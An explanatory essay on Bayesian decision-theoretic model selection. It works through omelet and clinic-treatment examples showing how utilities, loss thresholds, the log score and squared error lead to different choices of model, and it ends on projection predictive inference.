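# Choosing Statistical Models by Expected Utility

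## What is being chosen when a model is chosen?

Model selection is the part of statistics that deals with choosing among several models of the same data. An economist may have four equations relating household spending to income, and a hospital may have a dozen ways of predicting which patients will return within a month. Each must choose one or find a way to use them together. Statisticians usually rank the models by a general-purpose criterion that rewards a good fit to the data and, in most versions, penalises complexity. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers another way to judge a model. Because people pick a model in order to do something with it, they can judge it by how well things are likely to go for the person who uses it.

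### Models and their predictions

A statistical model is a set of assumptions that assigns probabilities to data. These probabilities nearly always depend on parameters, which are numbers the model leaves open. For example, a cook may want to know how likely an egg is to be rotten. One model, M_1, assumes that every egg has the same chance θ of being rotten, whatever its age. Another, M_2, allows one chance for fresh eggs and a different one for old eggs. These are the cook's candidate models, and in general M_k stands for the k-th candidate.

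Neither model comes with a value for its parameters. A Bayesian statistician handles this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about the parameters before the data come in. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the data D to give the posterior, which expresses beliefs afterwards:

p(θ | D, M_k) ∝ p(D | θ, M_k) × p(θ | M_k)

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each value of θ by the probability of the data given that value, then rescales the weights so that they total one.

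Suppose the cook has opened 18 eggs, 15 fresh and 3 old, and all were good. Assume a flat prior, so that every rate of rottenness between 0 and 1 is equally believable at the start. This is unrealistic for eggs, but it keeps the arithmetic short. Under M_1, the posterior is concentrated near zero, because a high rate would make 18 good eggs very unlikely. Under M_2, the rate for old eggs stays much more uncertain, because only three old eggs have been opened.

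What the cook needs is a statement about the next egg, and θ is only a means to that. The predictive distribution provides it, by averaging the model's probabilities over the posterior:

p(ỹ | D, M_k) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ, M_k) p(θ | D, M_k) dθ

Here ỹ is the next observation. With a flat prior, the integral gives the chance that the next egg is rotten as the number of rotten eggs seen plus one, divided by the number of eggs seen plus two. If the next egg is an old one, M_1 uses all 18 eggs and gives 1/20, or 5%, while M_2 uses only the three old ones and gives 1/5, or 20%. The two models' predictions for the same egg differ by a factor of four, even though the data are the same.

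### Decisions and expected utility

Whether that difference matters depends on what the cook is about to do. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, build a decision problem from four parts:

- the available actions, a;
- an unknown quantity, ω, which determines how well each action turns out;
- a utility function, u(a, ω), a number saying how good the outcome is for the decision maker if she takes action a and the unknown quantity turns out to be ω;
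- current beliefs about the unknown quantity, p(ω | D).

*Savage's Omelet* (Jeffrey, 2022) retells Leonard Savage's example of such a problem. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth still unbroken. The cook can break the sixth egg straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to inspect it, or throw it away. The unknown quantity ω is whether that egg is good or rotten, and a rotten egg in the bowl would ruin the whole omelet. We can measure utility in eggs' worth of omelet and subtract three tenths of an egg for washing the saucer.

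| Action | Utility if the egg is good | Utility if it is rotten | Expected utility at a 5% chance of rotten | Expected utility at a 20% chance of rotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the bowl | 6 | 0 | 5.70 | 4.80 |
| Break into a saucer | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.65 | 5.50 |
| Throw away | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The last two columns hold the expected utility of each action, the average of its utilities weighted by belief. In general notation,

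ū(a) = ∫ u(a, ω) p(ω | D) dω

with a sum in place of the integral when ω can take only a few values, as here. The rule is to take the action for which this number is highest. At a 5% chance of rottenness the cook should use the bowl, and at 20% the saucer. The switch comes at 6%, and above 70% the egg should go in the bin.

The best action depends on utilities as well as beliefs. If the chance of a rotten egg stays at 20% but washing the saucer is as bad as losing a whole egg, the expected utility of using the saucer falls to 4.8, and throwing the egg away becomes the best action. Many statisticians write the same problem with a loss, which is a utility with its sign reversed, and choose the action with the smallest expected loss.

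The unknown quantity can be a future observation, a parameter, or the identity of the true model. Vehtari and Ojanen prefer future observations because one can eventually see them and calculate the utility of a prediction, whereas nobody normally gets to see a parameter. In a forecasting problem, the action may be to report a single number or a whole probability distribution.

*Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* (Zappia, 2026) traces the idea of maximising average utility, rather than, say, avoiding the worst case, to Daniel Bernoulli. In 1738 he proposed that people should value a gamble by its expected utility instead of its expected monetary value. Economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall later rejected the proposal because they thought it impossible to separate the pleasure or displeasure of gambling from the utility of what one might win.

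The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way around this in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926 that was published in 1931, after his death. He showed how to recover both a person's utilities and her probabilities from the bets she would accept. The method starts with an event for which she is indifferent between the two sides of a bet, so her probability for it must be one half. Bets on that event can then be used to compare differences in utility and so put numbers on the utilities. After that, her probability for any other event follows from one further choice. On the table's scale, a cook who is indifferent between a guaranteed five-egg omelet and breaking the sixth egg into the bowl must believe that the egg is good with probability 5/6.

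In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, apparently unaware of Ramsey's work, proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. They took the probabilities as given, as in a lottery. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) extended the result to personal probabilities. Statistics needs that extension because most questions about data don't come with given probabilities.

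The axioms guarantee little more than consistency. Ramsey granted that beliefs should also agree with the facts, but he only sketched how to ensure this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four challenges to it: unbounded values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Imprecise probabilities seem the most awkward of these for a statistician, who often has to make up a prior.

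### A model as an action

Choosing between M_1 and M_2 is an action, just like choosing what to do with an egg, and it fits the same scheme. Vehtari and Ojanen describe it as two decisions in sequence. The decision maker selects a model M_k, then uses it to select a further action. The utility is determined only after the second decision, when ω becomes known. For this cook, choosing a model amounts to choosing where to break the egg, because a cook who chooses M_1 will believe the risk is 5% and use the bowl, while one who chooses M_2 will believe it is 20% and use the saucer.

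To compare the two choices, we need beliefs that do not assume one of the models is true. Suppose the cook is sure that either M_1 or M_2 is true, and thought them equally likely at the start. The probability of the record of 18 good eggs, averaged over the flat priors, is 1/19 under M_1 and 1/64 under M_2. Bayes' theorem then gives posterior model probabilities, p(M_k | D), of about 77% for M_1 and 23% for M_2. Weighting the two models' predictions by these probabilities gives an 8.4% chance that the egg is rotten.

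At 8.4%, the bowl has an expected utility of 5.49 and the saucer 5.62. M_2 is therefore the better model to choose, although M_1 is more than three times as probable. Acting on M_2 when M_1 is true means a little unnecessary washing-up, while acting on M_1 when M_2 is true carries a one-in-five risk of losing the whole omelet. The margin is only about an eighth of an egg. If washing the saucer were as bad as losing half an egg, M_1 would be the better choice, even with the same data, models and beliefs.

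Kadane and Dickey (1980), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Simplification of Models*, observed the same thing in working scientists, who sometimes use a simple model and sometimes a complicated one to study the same phenomenon with the same data. They attribute this to a change in the scientist's purpose, and therefore in her utility function, rather than in her view of the truth.

If a researcher only wants to name the true model, and gains nothing from choosing one that is merely close to it, then ω is the identity of the true model and no second action follows the choice. But people who fit models mostly want to forecast, set a budget or treat a patient.

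Two related tasks are easy to confuse with choosing a model. One is assessing a single model, which means estimating how well its user can expect to do. Vehtari and Ojanen assess what they call the actual belief model, the distribution that describes what the decision maker really believes about future data. For the cook, this model is the weighted mixture with its 8.4%, and the assessment is the expected utility of the best action under that mixture, 5.62. That figure is meaningful only when compared with a baseline, such as the cook's existing practice. If the cook has always thrown doubtful eggs away, the baseline is 5, and the modelling gains about 0.6 of an egg. The units matter here because somebody has to judge whether the gain justifies the effort. They matter much less when choosing among candidates, where only the order has to be right, so a measure that the person paying for the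 work can't interpret may still be adequate for ranking the models.

The other task is model averaging, which uses all the candidates at once, each weighted by its posterior model probability:

p(ỹ | D) = Σ_k p(ỹ | D, M_k) p(M_k | D)

The cook did this to reach 8.4%, and could have used that figure to decide about the saucer without choosing a model. *Statistical Model Comparison in Marketing Research* recommends the same approach to firms. Marketing analysts typically select one model first, then use it to guide policy decisions. In the paper's example, a company must set its advertising budget without knowing the form of the relation between advertising and sales. Averaging over the possible models gives the company a predictive distribution it can use directly to set the budget.

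Gutiérrez-Peña (2022), in *Model selection as point estimation*, treats selection as the special case of averaging in which one model gets all the weight. On this view, selection is a restriction, and the decision maker would want a reason to accept it, such as that a simpler model takes less computation to run or is easier to explain.

Statisticians came to this view of model choice gradually. Dennis Lindley applied it in 1968 to the choice of variables in a regression, an equation that predicts one quantity from several others, and weighed the cost of measuring each variable against the accuracy it added. Kadane and Dickey, also working on regression, proposed asking whether a simplification is useful to assume instead of whether it is true. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith gave the general formulation in their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, where they also distinguished the case in which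 one candidate is true from cases in which none need be. Jane Key, Luis Pericchi and Smith argued in "Bayesian Model Choice: What and Why?" (1999) that the purpose of comparing models should determine how to compare them. Vehtari and Ojanen base their formulation on these last two works.

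## Why should the decision determine how models are compared?

Key, Pericchi and Smith argue that no way of comparing models suits every occasion. *Discrimination for Two Way Models with Insurance Application* (Brown and Buckley, 2018) summarises their view that the criterion should depend on the decision the comparison serves and on how the analyst views the models. The analyst therefore needs a utility that specifies which aspects of a model's performance matter most. For example, an insurer setting premiums may worry much more about underestimating claims than about overestimating them.

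Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People compare models because they intend to use one of them for something.
2. The candidates go wrong in different ways, and usually none is best in every respect.
3. Any criterion that ranks them must therefore weigh some errors against others.
4. How much an error costs depends on what the user does with the model.
5. So the criterion should weigh errors as the decision at hand does.

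The analyst's standpoint matters because the expected loss from an error depends on both its probability and its severity. An analyst who assumes that one of the candidate models is true (the M-closed standpoint) can calculate how likely each error is from the candidates alone. Otherwise she needs a separate belief model to judge the candidates against (M-completed) or a way to compare them without one (M-open).

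### Modelling without a decision

The assumption that people compare models in order to use them fits a planner better than a scientist. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, recalls a distinction the economist Trygve Haavelmo drew in 1943 between economists who, like astronomers, cannot interfere with what they model and those who model the economy to change it. An astronomer in 1943 had no decision to make about the planets, and it seems natural to say he simply wanted the true model.

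Kadane and Dickey think truth is a poor standard for comparing models. Economists know before seeing any data that nearly all their models are literally false, so a test of whether a model is exactly true will nearly always reject it once the sample is large enough. The result then depends more on the sample size than on how wrong the model is. Kadane and Dickey therefore ask whether a simplification is useful.

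Their results for regression show how much these approaches can differ. Suppose that leaving a variable out of an equation raises the average squared error in the data by 0.01, when the remaining errors have a variance of 1. A conventional significance test at the 5% level rejects the simpler equation once the total increase across the sample passes about 3.84. With 100 observations the total is 1, and the test does not reject it. With 10,000 the total is 100, and the test rejects it decisively. A Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses assign to the data, has a threshold that rises with the logarithm of the sample size, which only delays the rejection. A forecaster who has to pay for the variable compares the reduction of 0.01 in squared error per forecast with the cost of measurement. If measuring the variable costs the equivalent of 0.05, she leaves it out at either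 sample size, even if she is certain that its effect is not zero.

A researcher can also have a purpose without facing a decision. *Model Selection via Focused Information Criteria for Complex Data* (2026) develops criteria for ecologists that rank models by how well they estimate one chosen quantity, such as the probability of crossing a threshold. The criterion still depends on what the researcher wants to know, although nobody has specified an action or a payoff. An astronomer who wants only to find the true model also has a utility. So the argument still holds in these cases, provided that "use" includes answering a question.

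### Does every criterion weigh errors?

For the cook, whose averaged belief is 8.4%, choosing M_1 (and so the bowl) is better than choosing M_2 (and so the saucer) only if washing the saucer is worse than losing 0.42 of an egg. If washing it is as bad as losing between 0.25 and 0.42 of an egg, M_2 is better. Below 0.25, both models lead to the saucer, so the choice between them makes no difference. A cook who picks M_1 because it is more probable is still trading off the risk to the omelet against the washing-up, even if she considered neither.

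In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, Jessica Hullman (2025) makes much the same argument about studies of how well people make decisions. She argues that any such evaluation assumes some decision problem, and that evaluators differ only in whether they make it explicit.

A criterion may not maximise any definite utility. The deviance information criterion, or DIC, scores a Bayesian model by its fit to the data, with a penalty for its effective number of parameters. Draper and Krnjajic (2007), in *Bayesian model specification*, treat predictive accuracy as its utility, but *Two discussions of the paper "Bayesian measures of model complexity and fit"* (2013) disputes that any loss function leads to DIC without "massive approximations". If that is right, the claim about weights holds only in a weaker form. Each choice between two models favours some errors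 over others, but a criterion's choices across many problems need not reflect any consistent set of weights. This does little to defend the criterion, since it is hard to see why anyone would want weights that arise by accident.

An analyst could also decline to rank the models. According to the same discussion of DIC, a single number per model hides too much, and models should be compared on how well they recover several features of the phenomenon. This produces a list of strengths and weaknesses, but whoever has to pick a model must still weigh them.

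### How much the costs matter

That different uses make different errors expensive is the least controversial part of the argument. It is less obvious how much detail about the costs an analyst needs. Kadane and Dickey examine the simplest case, in which somebody must act either as if a hypothesis H is true or as if it is false. Let V be the advantage of accepting H over rejecting it, and suppose that on average V is positive if H is true and negative if it is false. Accepting H is then at least as good as rejecting it when

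P(H | D) / P(not H | D) ≥ −E[V | not H, D] / E[V | H, D]

The left side is the posterior odds, the usual output of a Bayesian test. The right side is the expected loss from wrongly accepting H divided by the expected gain from rightly accepting it. If the loss is the same for every wrong acceptance and the gain is the same for every right one, the right side is a fixed number, and the decision maker needs only the odds.

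The odds on a hypothesis H don't always settle whether to accept it, because the loss from wrongly accepting it can depend on the data. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of H, and accepting it gains 1 if it is true. If the data suggest that H, if false, is only slightly wrong, so that accepting it would lose about 2, a researcher should accept it. If they suggest that it would be badly wrong, with a loss of about 6, she should reject it at the same odds. Kadane and Dickey prove that the odds are enough in general only when the losses are constant. They consider constant losses unrealistic for most practical problems, because it nearly always matters how far a false hypothesis is from the truth.

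The choice among standard criteria can also depend on how much each kind of error matters. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Model Choice*, Karhunen compared nine algorithms for selecting regression models, using losses that weigh detecting real effects against avoiding false ones. For researchers who want to avoid false positives, Karhunen recommends BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily as the sample grows, or a variant of it. Failing that, Karhunen advises them to report nothing.

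### From some weights to the right weights

Even if weights are unavoidable, they need not come from the decision. A scientific field could agree on one set of weights and use it everywhere, so that readers could compare results from different laboratories. To rule this out, the argument needs the further premise that the person choosing wants her decision to turn out as well as possible.

If u and p(ω | D) accurately express a decision maker's utilities and beliefs, the model with the highest expected utility is by definition the one she expects to do best with. A criterion with different weights can at best select a model with the same expected utility. Most of the practical difficulty is in meeting that condition. Eliciting a utility takes time, people get their own utilities wrong, and a limited sample may give a poor estimate of expected utility. A rough general-purpose criterion could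 then lead to better decisions than a carefully tailored one.

In *Bayesian Model Specification* (2011), David Draper, a Bayesian statistician, describes someone searching for a model who keeps asking whether the new model is better than the old one and whether it is good enough to stop. Draper responds to both questions by asking "for what purpose?" Under his Modeling-As-Decision Principle, stating the purpose turns model specification into a decision problem, which the statistician should solve by maximising expected utility, with a utility tailored to the problem. He adds that this is hard work, and that people badly want generic methods that come close enough. Brown and Buckley, for example, set out the decision-theoretic approach but note that one cannot always specify a utility, and they compare their insurance models by posterior model probability and DIC.

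An analyst can rank two models without asking whether either is worth using, but must eventually decide when to stop looking for a better one. Draper and Krnjajic argue that anyone who makes this decision has chosen a utility, implicitly or explicitly. They recommend choosing it explicitly, based on how people will use the model.

Draper (2009) gives an example from health policy. To find substandard hospitals, analysts compare the number of patients who die within 30 days with the number expected given how sick the patients were on admission. Collecting each measure of sickness costs money, so analysts should leave out an expensive measure that predicts poorly. They can put cost and accuracy on one scale and maximise expected utility, or set a budget and maximise accuracy within it. A criterion that only counts parameters would treat cheap and expensive measures alike.

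We can still use general-purpose criteria, but we should judge them by how well they serve the decision. Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin applied that standard to BIC in a 1995 exchange with Adrian Raftery, which Gelman (2016) recalls. They agreed that Raftery's methods could point in better directions than classical tests, but thought the methods hit the target "only by serendipity".

### Judging models by the decisions they lead to

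Manski applies the same standard to econometrics, where a common practice is what he calls as-if optimization. The economist specifies a model, uses the data to calculate a point estimate ω̂(D) of the unknown quantity, and then takes the action that would be best if the estimate were exactly right:

a(D) = argmax_a u(a, ω̂(D))

Economists often defend this by proving that the estimate approaches the truth as the sample grows, provided the model is correct. Manski replies that real samples are finite and the model may be wrong. He would evaluate the whole procedure, from data to action, by calculating its average utility over the data sets that might arise under each possible value of ω:

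W(ω) = E[u(a(D), ω) | ω]

The calculation has to cover every value of ω that the decision maker thinks possible, including values that the model rules out, because otherwise the model would be evaluated under its own assumptions.

A prediction problem that Manski studied with Jeff Dominitz shows why. Suppose an outcome lies between 0 and 1, and 20% of the people in a survey do not respond. The usual model assumes that nonrespondents resemble respondents, so it predicts the respondents' average. If every respondent scores 1 and every nonrespondent would have scored 0, the model predicts 1 but the population average is 0.8, a squared error of 0.04. Dominitz and Manski instead predict the midpoint between the averages that would result if the missing scores were all 0 and if they were all 1. Here the midpoint is 0.9, and its squared error is 0.01. But if the nonrespondents would also have scored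 1, the usual prediction is right and the midpoint has a squared error of 0.01. The usual model is therefore useful to someone with good reason to think nonrespondents resemble respondents, but risky otherwise.

A decision maker can compare procedures across all values of ω by weighting the values by her beliefs, which again gives expected utility. Manski more often uses regret, the shortfall from the best action available in a given state, and prefers the procedure whose largest regret is smallest. With Aleksey Tetenov, he applied this to a choice between two treatments after a trial with 145 patients on each. Choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial loses, at worst, an average of about one success per hundred patients, while using a conventional 5% significance test loses up to five. The test strictly limits one kind of mistake without accounting for how much each mistake would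 harm patients. A doctor may have good reasons to favour an established treatment, but those reasons belong in the utility, where their size can affect the result.

One can accept that the decision should govern the comparison without agreeing to maximise expected utility. One could instead minimise the largest regret, which requires no prior. Smith (2011), in *All models are wrong, but some are dangerous*, similarly recommends selecting models in the context of each question, but denies that a decision-relevant probability distribution over them must exist.

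### Manipulation

A tailored utility gives analysts a way to get the result they want. An analyst who wants the cook to adopt M_1 can say that washing the saucer is as bad as losing 0.45 of an egg, and one who prefers M_2 can say 0.40. Neither figure is absurd. A conventional criterion has no such number to adjust, which is an advantage when readers do not trust the analyst.

The advantage is smaller than it looks, because there are many conventional criteria and an analyst who tries several and reports only one has some of the same freedom. Critics can at least challenge an explicit utility. Hullman argues that people who have not formalised their objective will struggle to state the limitations of their analysis. She also suggests trying a range of plausible utilities when people can't agree on one. For the cook, this would mean reporting that the better model changes when washing-up is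 valued at 0.42 of an egg, so that readers could apply their own valuation. This works well when one number is disputed, but probably much less well when a dozen are.

Analysts can also commit to rules for comparing models before they see the results. *A Landau-Ginzburg Phenomenology of Sleep-Stage Transitions* (2026) sets its rules in advance for comparing four kinds of model of how sleepers move between sleep stages. To win, a model must predict data from people left out of the fitting better than its rival by more than one standard error, and must also win on a second criterion. These criteria are general-purpose, but a team could commit to a utility tailored to its decision in the same way.

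It would also help if the utility came from someone other than the analyst. Manski mentions a 1971 proposal by the economist Ragnar Frisch that econometricians work out a politician's preferences by asking her to choose between hypothetical policies. The politician might have interests that the public does not share, but then the dispute is over whose utility should count, and a general-purpose criterion would not settle it.

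### One model for several decisions

Often there is no single decision. Tjalling Koopmans and William Hood wrote in 1953 that economists' estimates were "raw materials" for solving many prediction problems. Manski observes that researchers and planners commonly work in separate institutions, so the people who choose a model may never meet the people who act on it.

When the decisions are known, the simplest answer is to use a different model for each. Kadane and Dickey use a single predictive distribution to calculate the expected utility of every simplified predictor, so that one department of a company doesn't plan for a boom while another plans for a slump. The departments share the same beliefs about the future but can simplify them differently, because one can tolerate errors that would harm the other.

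An agency that publishes one forecast for everybody must compare models over the range of decisions its readers might face. If it knows too little about those decisions to write down a utility, it must use a general-purpose score instead.

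## How is the expected utility of choosing a model calculated?

A decision maker who knows her decision and its costs can calculate the expected utility of choosing model M_k in the same way as that of any other action:

ū(M_k) = ∫ u(M_k, ω) p(ω | D) dω

The best model is the one with the largest ū(M_k). Brown and Buckley write the problem this way for insurers, and the lecture notes *Model comparison* do the same for models in general. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) averages over the true process behind the data instead of over anyone's beliefs. A decision maker would most like to have this average, but calculating it requires knowing the process, so in practice she needs to use beliefs or an estimate instead.

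### From a model to an action

The utility u(M_k, ω) depends mainly on the action that M_k leads its user to take, so Vehtari and Ojanen calculate the expected utility in two stages. The first finds the action that would be best if M_k's predictive distribution were correct:

â_k = argmax_a ∫ u(a, ω) p(ω | D, M_k) dω

The second works out how good that action is under the belief model:

ū(M_k) = ∫ u(â_k, ω) p(ω | D) dω

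The two integrals look alike but use different probabilities. M_k's own probabilities are used only to choose the action. For the cook, M_1's 5% risk led to choosing the bowl, but the bowl's expected utility of 5.49 was calculated using the believed risk of 8.4%.

Some costs depend on the model, such as the cost of measuring the variables it needs. Vehtari and Ojanen allow for these by adding a model-specific term to the utility.

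### A treatment decision

Suppose a clinic sees two types of patient, A and B, which are equally common and easy to tell apart. The clinic believes that 10% of type A patients and 60% of type B patients have a disease. It has two candidate models. M_1 predicts risks of 0.25 for type A and 0.60 for type B, while M_2 predicts 0.10 and 0.40. Each model matches the clinic's beliefs about only one type. The unknown quantity ω is the next patient's type and whether she has the disease, and an action is a policy that states which types to treat.

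Needless treatment has a loss of c, a missed case has a loss of 1 − c, and a correct decision has no loss. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use these losses in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* and explain why the first two add up to one. They start with a loss of c for treating anyone, sick or healthy, and a loss of 1 for leaving disease untreated. Even perfect foresight could not avoid the loss of c for a sick patient, so Flores and colleagues subtract it, which leaves no loss for treating that patient and 1 − c for missing the disease.

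For a patient whose risk is p, treatment has an expected loss of (1 − p)c and no treatment has an expected loss of p(1 − c). The difference is

(1 − p)c − p(1 − c) = c − p

so the clinic should treat her if p is greater than c. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the rule for costs on any scale: if treating a sick patient gains P and treating a healthy one loses L, the threshold is L/(L + P). Choosing c is therefore a clinical judgement about relative harm. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of an invasive procedure for suspected cancer. If missing a cancer is four times as harmful as performing the procedure unnecessarily, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2.

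At c = 0.2, both of M_1's predictions are above the threshold, so a clinic using M_1 treats everybody. We calculate the expected loss from the believed risks. Among type A patients, 90% are healthy and get needless treatment, with a loss of 0.2 each, for an average of 0.18. Among type B patients, 40% are healthy, so the average is 0.08. The expected loss for the next patient is halfway between these averages, at 0.13. A clinic using M_2 treats only type B. It misses the 10% of type A patients who are sick, with a loss of 0.8 each, for an average of 0.08. The average for type B is still 0.08, so the expected loss is also 0.08.

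| c | Model used | Types treated | Expected loss, type A | Expected loss, type B | Expected loss, next patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | M_1 | A and B | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.130 |
| 0.2 | M_2 | B | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | M_1 | B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | M_2 | neither | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.175 |

At c = 0.5 the ranking reverses, although the models and beliefs are the same. Both kinds of error now carry the same loss, and doubling the expected loss gives the ordinary error rate, as *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) points out. The error rate is 25% for M_1 and 35% for M_2.

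At both values of c, the better model leads the clinic to treat type B and leave type A alone, which is also the best action under the clinic's own beliefs. No candidate could do better, because the clinic could have chosen the action â_k without any model, so its expected utility cannot exceed that of the best action under those beliefs. A model can reach this maximum even if it is quite wrong. M_2 understates the risk for type B by a third, but at c = 0.2 this error does not reduce the clinic's expected utility, because 0.40 and 0.60 are both above the threshold.

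The margin is 0.05 in each case. If M_2 required a blood test that cost more than 0.05 per patient on the same scale, M_1 would also be the better choice at c = 0.2.

### Why not use each model's own probabilities?

If M_k's probabilities were used in both stages, the clinic would not have to state its beliefs, but each model would be evaluated by its own probabilities. At c = 0.5, the expected loss of M_1 is 0.1625 according to M_1's probabilities, and that of M_2 is 0.125 according to M_2's. M_2 appears better, although it is worse by 0.05 according to the clinic's beliefs. It appears better because it underestimates how many type B patients are sick. M_2 leads the clinic to leave these patients untreated, and the loss calculated from its own probabilities leaves out most of the resulting harm from missed cases.

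Statisticians have proposed criteria of this kind, which Vehtari and Ojanen call self-predictive. They warn that such a criterion will select a candidate whose predictions have zero variance. The clinic's equivalent is a model that gives every patient a zero risk of disease, which leads the clinic to treat nobody. The model's expected loss is zero by its own probabilities, but at c = 0.2 it is 0.28 by the clinic's beliefs, more than three times that of M_2.

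One could first check each model's predictions against the data and discard the models that fail. This would rule out the zero-risk model as soon as somebody fell ill. The check is less reliable for flexible models, because a badly overfitted model can match the data it was fitted to and still make predictions that are far too confident.

### Why the log score disagrees

The log score, a common default for comparing models, is the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual outcome. Under the clinic's beliefs, M_1 has the higher expected score, at −0.535 compared with −0.540 for M_2. These scores do not depend on c, so a clinic that used them at c = 0.2 would choose the worse model for its decision.

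A wrong prediction harms the clinic only when it falls on the wrong side of the threshold c. When it does, the extra expected loss for that patient is the distance between c and the believed risk p, as the earlier subtraction showed. M_1 predicts 0.25 for type A instead of 0.10, which changes who gets treatment only if c is between 0.10 and 0.25. M_2 predicts 0.40 for type B instead of 0.60, which matters only if c is between 0.40 and 0.60. At any other value of c, the two models lead to the same policy, so it doesn't matter which one is chosen.

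The log score combines the losses at every threshold. If L_k(c) is the expected loss from acting on M_k when needless treatment costs c, then

−(expected log score of M_k) = ∫₀¹ L_k(c) / (c(1 − c)) dc

Flores and colleagues trace this result to work by Shuford and others in 1966. In the integral, M_1's error about type A adds 0.036 to the total and M_2's error about type B adds 0.041, so M_1 is slightly better. M_2's error affects a wider range of thresholds and causes a larger maximum loss. The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) partly offsets this, since it is 6.25 at c = 0.2 and 4 at c = 0.5. With equal weight on every threshold, M_2's error would count for nearly twice as much as M_1's.

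Weights like these might suit someone who could face any threshold, but a clinic with c = 0.2 never benefits from M_1 being better around 0.5. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) compares real forecasts of solar flares and finds that whether the MCSTAT or ASSA forecast scores better depends on how the scoring rule weights the thresholds.

Some theories of choice are designed to judge models and actions by different standards. *How to Pick a Model if You Must* (Whitmeyer, 2026) derives a rule from a set of axioms. The rule keeps only the models with the highest expected log likelihood, then chooses actions by their expected payoff under those models. If the clinic's beliefs were true, this rule would select M_1 at both values of c and lose 0.05 per patient at c = 0.2. The axioms cover matters such as preferring a correct model to an incorrect one, but do not require the rule to choose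 the most profitable of several wrong models.

### Squared error

When the loss is squared error, the two-stage calculation has a simple general answer. Let ω be a number, such as next month's sales, and let the action a be a prediction of it, with loss (ω − a)². Write m for the mean of ω under the belief model and m_k for its mean under M_k. Splitting ω − a into (ω − m) + (m − a) and squaring gives, for any prediction a,

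E[(ω − a)²] = E[(ω − m)²] + 2(m − a) E[ω − m] + (m − a)²

where the averages are over the decision maker's beliefs. The middle term is zero, because m is the average of ω. The first term is the variance of ω, which no prediction can reduce. That leaves the squared distance between the prediction and m.

The same algebra works under M_k's probabilities, with m_k in place of m, so the first stage gives m_k as the best prediction for somebody who trusts M_k. Putting a = m_k into the second stage gives

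expected loss of choosing M_k = Var(ω | D) + (m − m_k)²

The variance is the same for every candidate, so the chosen model is the one whose predictive mean is closest to that of the belief model.

For the clinic, we can code disease as 1 and its absence as 0, so the predictive mean for each type is the predicted risk. M_1 is off by 0.15 for type A and 0 for type B, which gives an average squared distance of 0.011. M_2 is off by 0 for type A and 0.20 for type B, which gives 0.020. Adding the average variance of 0.165 gives expected losses of 0.176 for M_1 and 0.185 for M_2. M_1 is again the better choice, and the calculation again doesn't use the clinic's threshold.

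Squared error depends only on a model's mean, so a very overconfident model can tie with a perfect one. Whether this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a hospital's beliefs about how many beds it will need next week follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. One candidate model predicts a mean of 100 with a standard deviation of 2, and another predicts a mean of 103 with a standard deviation of 10. Their expected squared errors are 100 and 109, so the first model scores better. But suppose each missing bed costs nine times as much as each empty one. The best number of beds to prepare under any model is then its 90th percentile, which is about 103 for the first model and 116 for the second. Under the hospital's beliefs, the expected cost of preparing 103 beds is equivalent to about 30 empty beds, and that of preparing 116 is equivalent to about 18.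 The second model is therefore better for this decision, because the first greatly understates the risk of a busy week.

The log score takes account of the whole distribution, and somebody who trusts M_k does best under it by reporting M_k's own predictive distribution. Vehtari and Ojanen show that the model with the highest expected utility is then the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the belief model. This divergence is the average log score the user loses by reporting M_k's distribution instead of her own beliefs.

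### Fitting models to the beliefs

So far each model's predictions have come from M_k alone, and the decision maker's beliefs have served only to score the result. Projection uses those beliefs earlier. Of all the predictions that M_k is capable of making, it takes the one with the highest expected utility under the belief model. With the log score and a single value for the parameters, this means choosing

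θ̂_k = argmax_θ ∫ log p(ω | θ, M_k) p(ω | D) dω

and then using p(ω | θ̂_k, M_k) to predict. The decision maker still compares the candidates by their expected utility under her beliefs.

Suppose the clinic considers a third model that ignores the patient's type and gives everybody the same risk θ. In a small sample with unusually few cases, the ordinary fit might give θ = 0.18. At c = 0.2 the clinic would then treat nobody, with an expected loss of 0.28. Projection instead sets θ to 0.35, the average of the two believed risks, so the clinic would treat everybody and the expected loss would fall to 0.13. Projection does better here because the clinic's beliefs also draw on information outside the sample, such as earlier studies. The model is still worse than M_2 because it cannot distinguish the two types.

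Statisticians mostly use projection to simplify a model they already trust. *Advances in projection predictive inference* (McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of estimating body fat from 13 measurements, using data on 251 people. Measuring body fat accurately is expensive, and some of the substitute measurements have to be taken by hand with a tape measure, so the aim is to use as few of them as possible. The analyst first builds the best predictive model she can, called the reference model, which serves as the belief model. She then projects it onto smaller models and looks for the smallest set of measurements that predicts nearly as well.

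Projection has a practical advantage over fitting every candidate separately because it needs a prior only for the reference model. The two-stage calculation needs a prior for the parameters of each model, and dozens of priors can be difficult to make consistent with one another. Projection can also preserve some of what the analyst learned from variables that the smaller model leaves out, whereas an ordinary fit ignores those variables.

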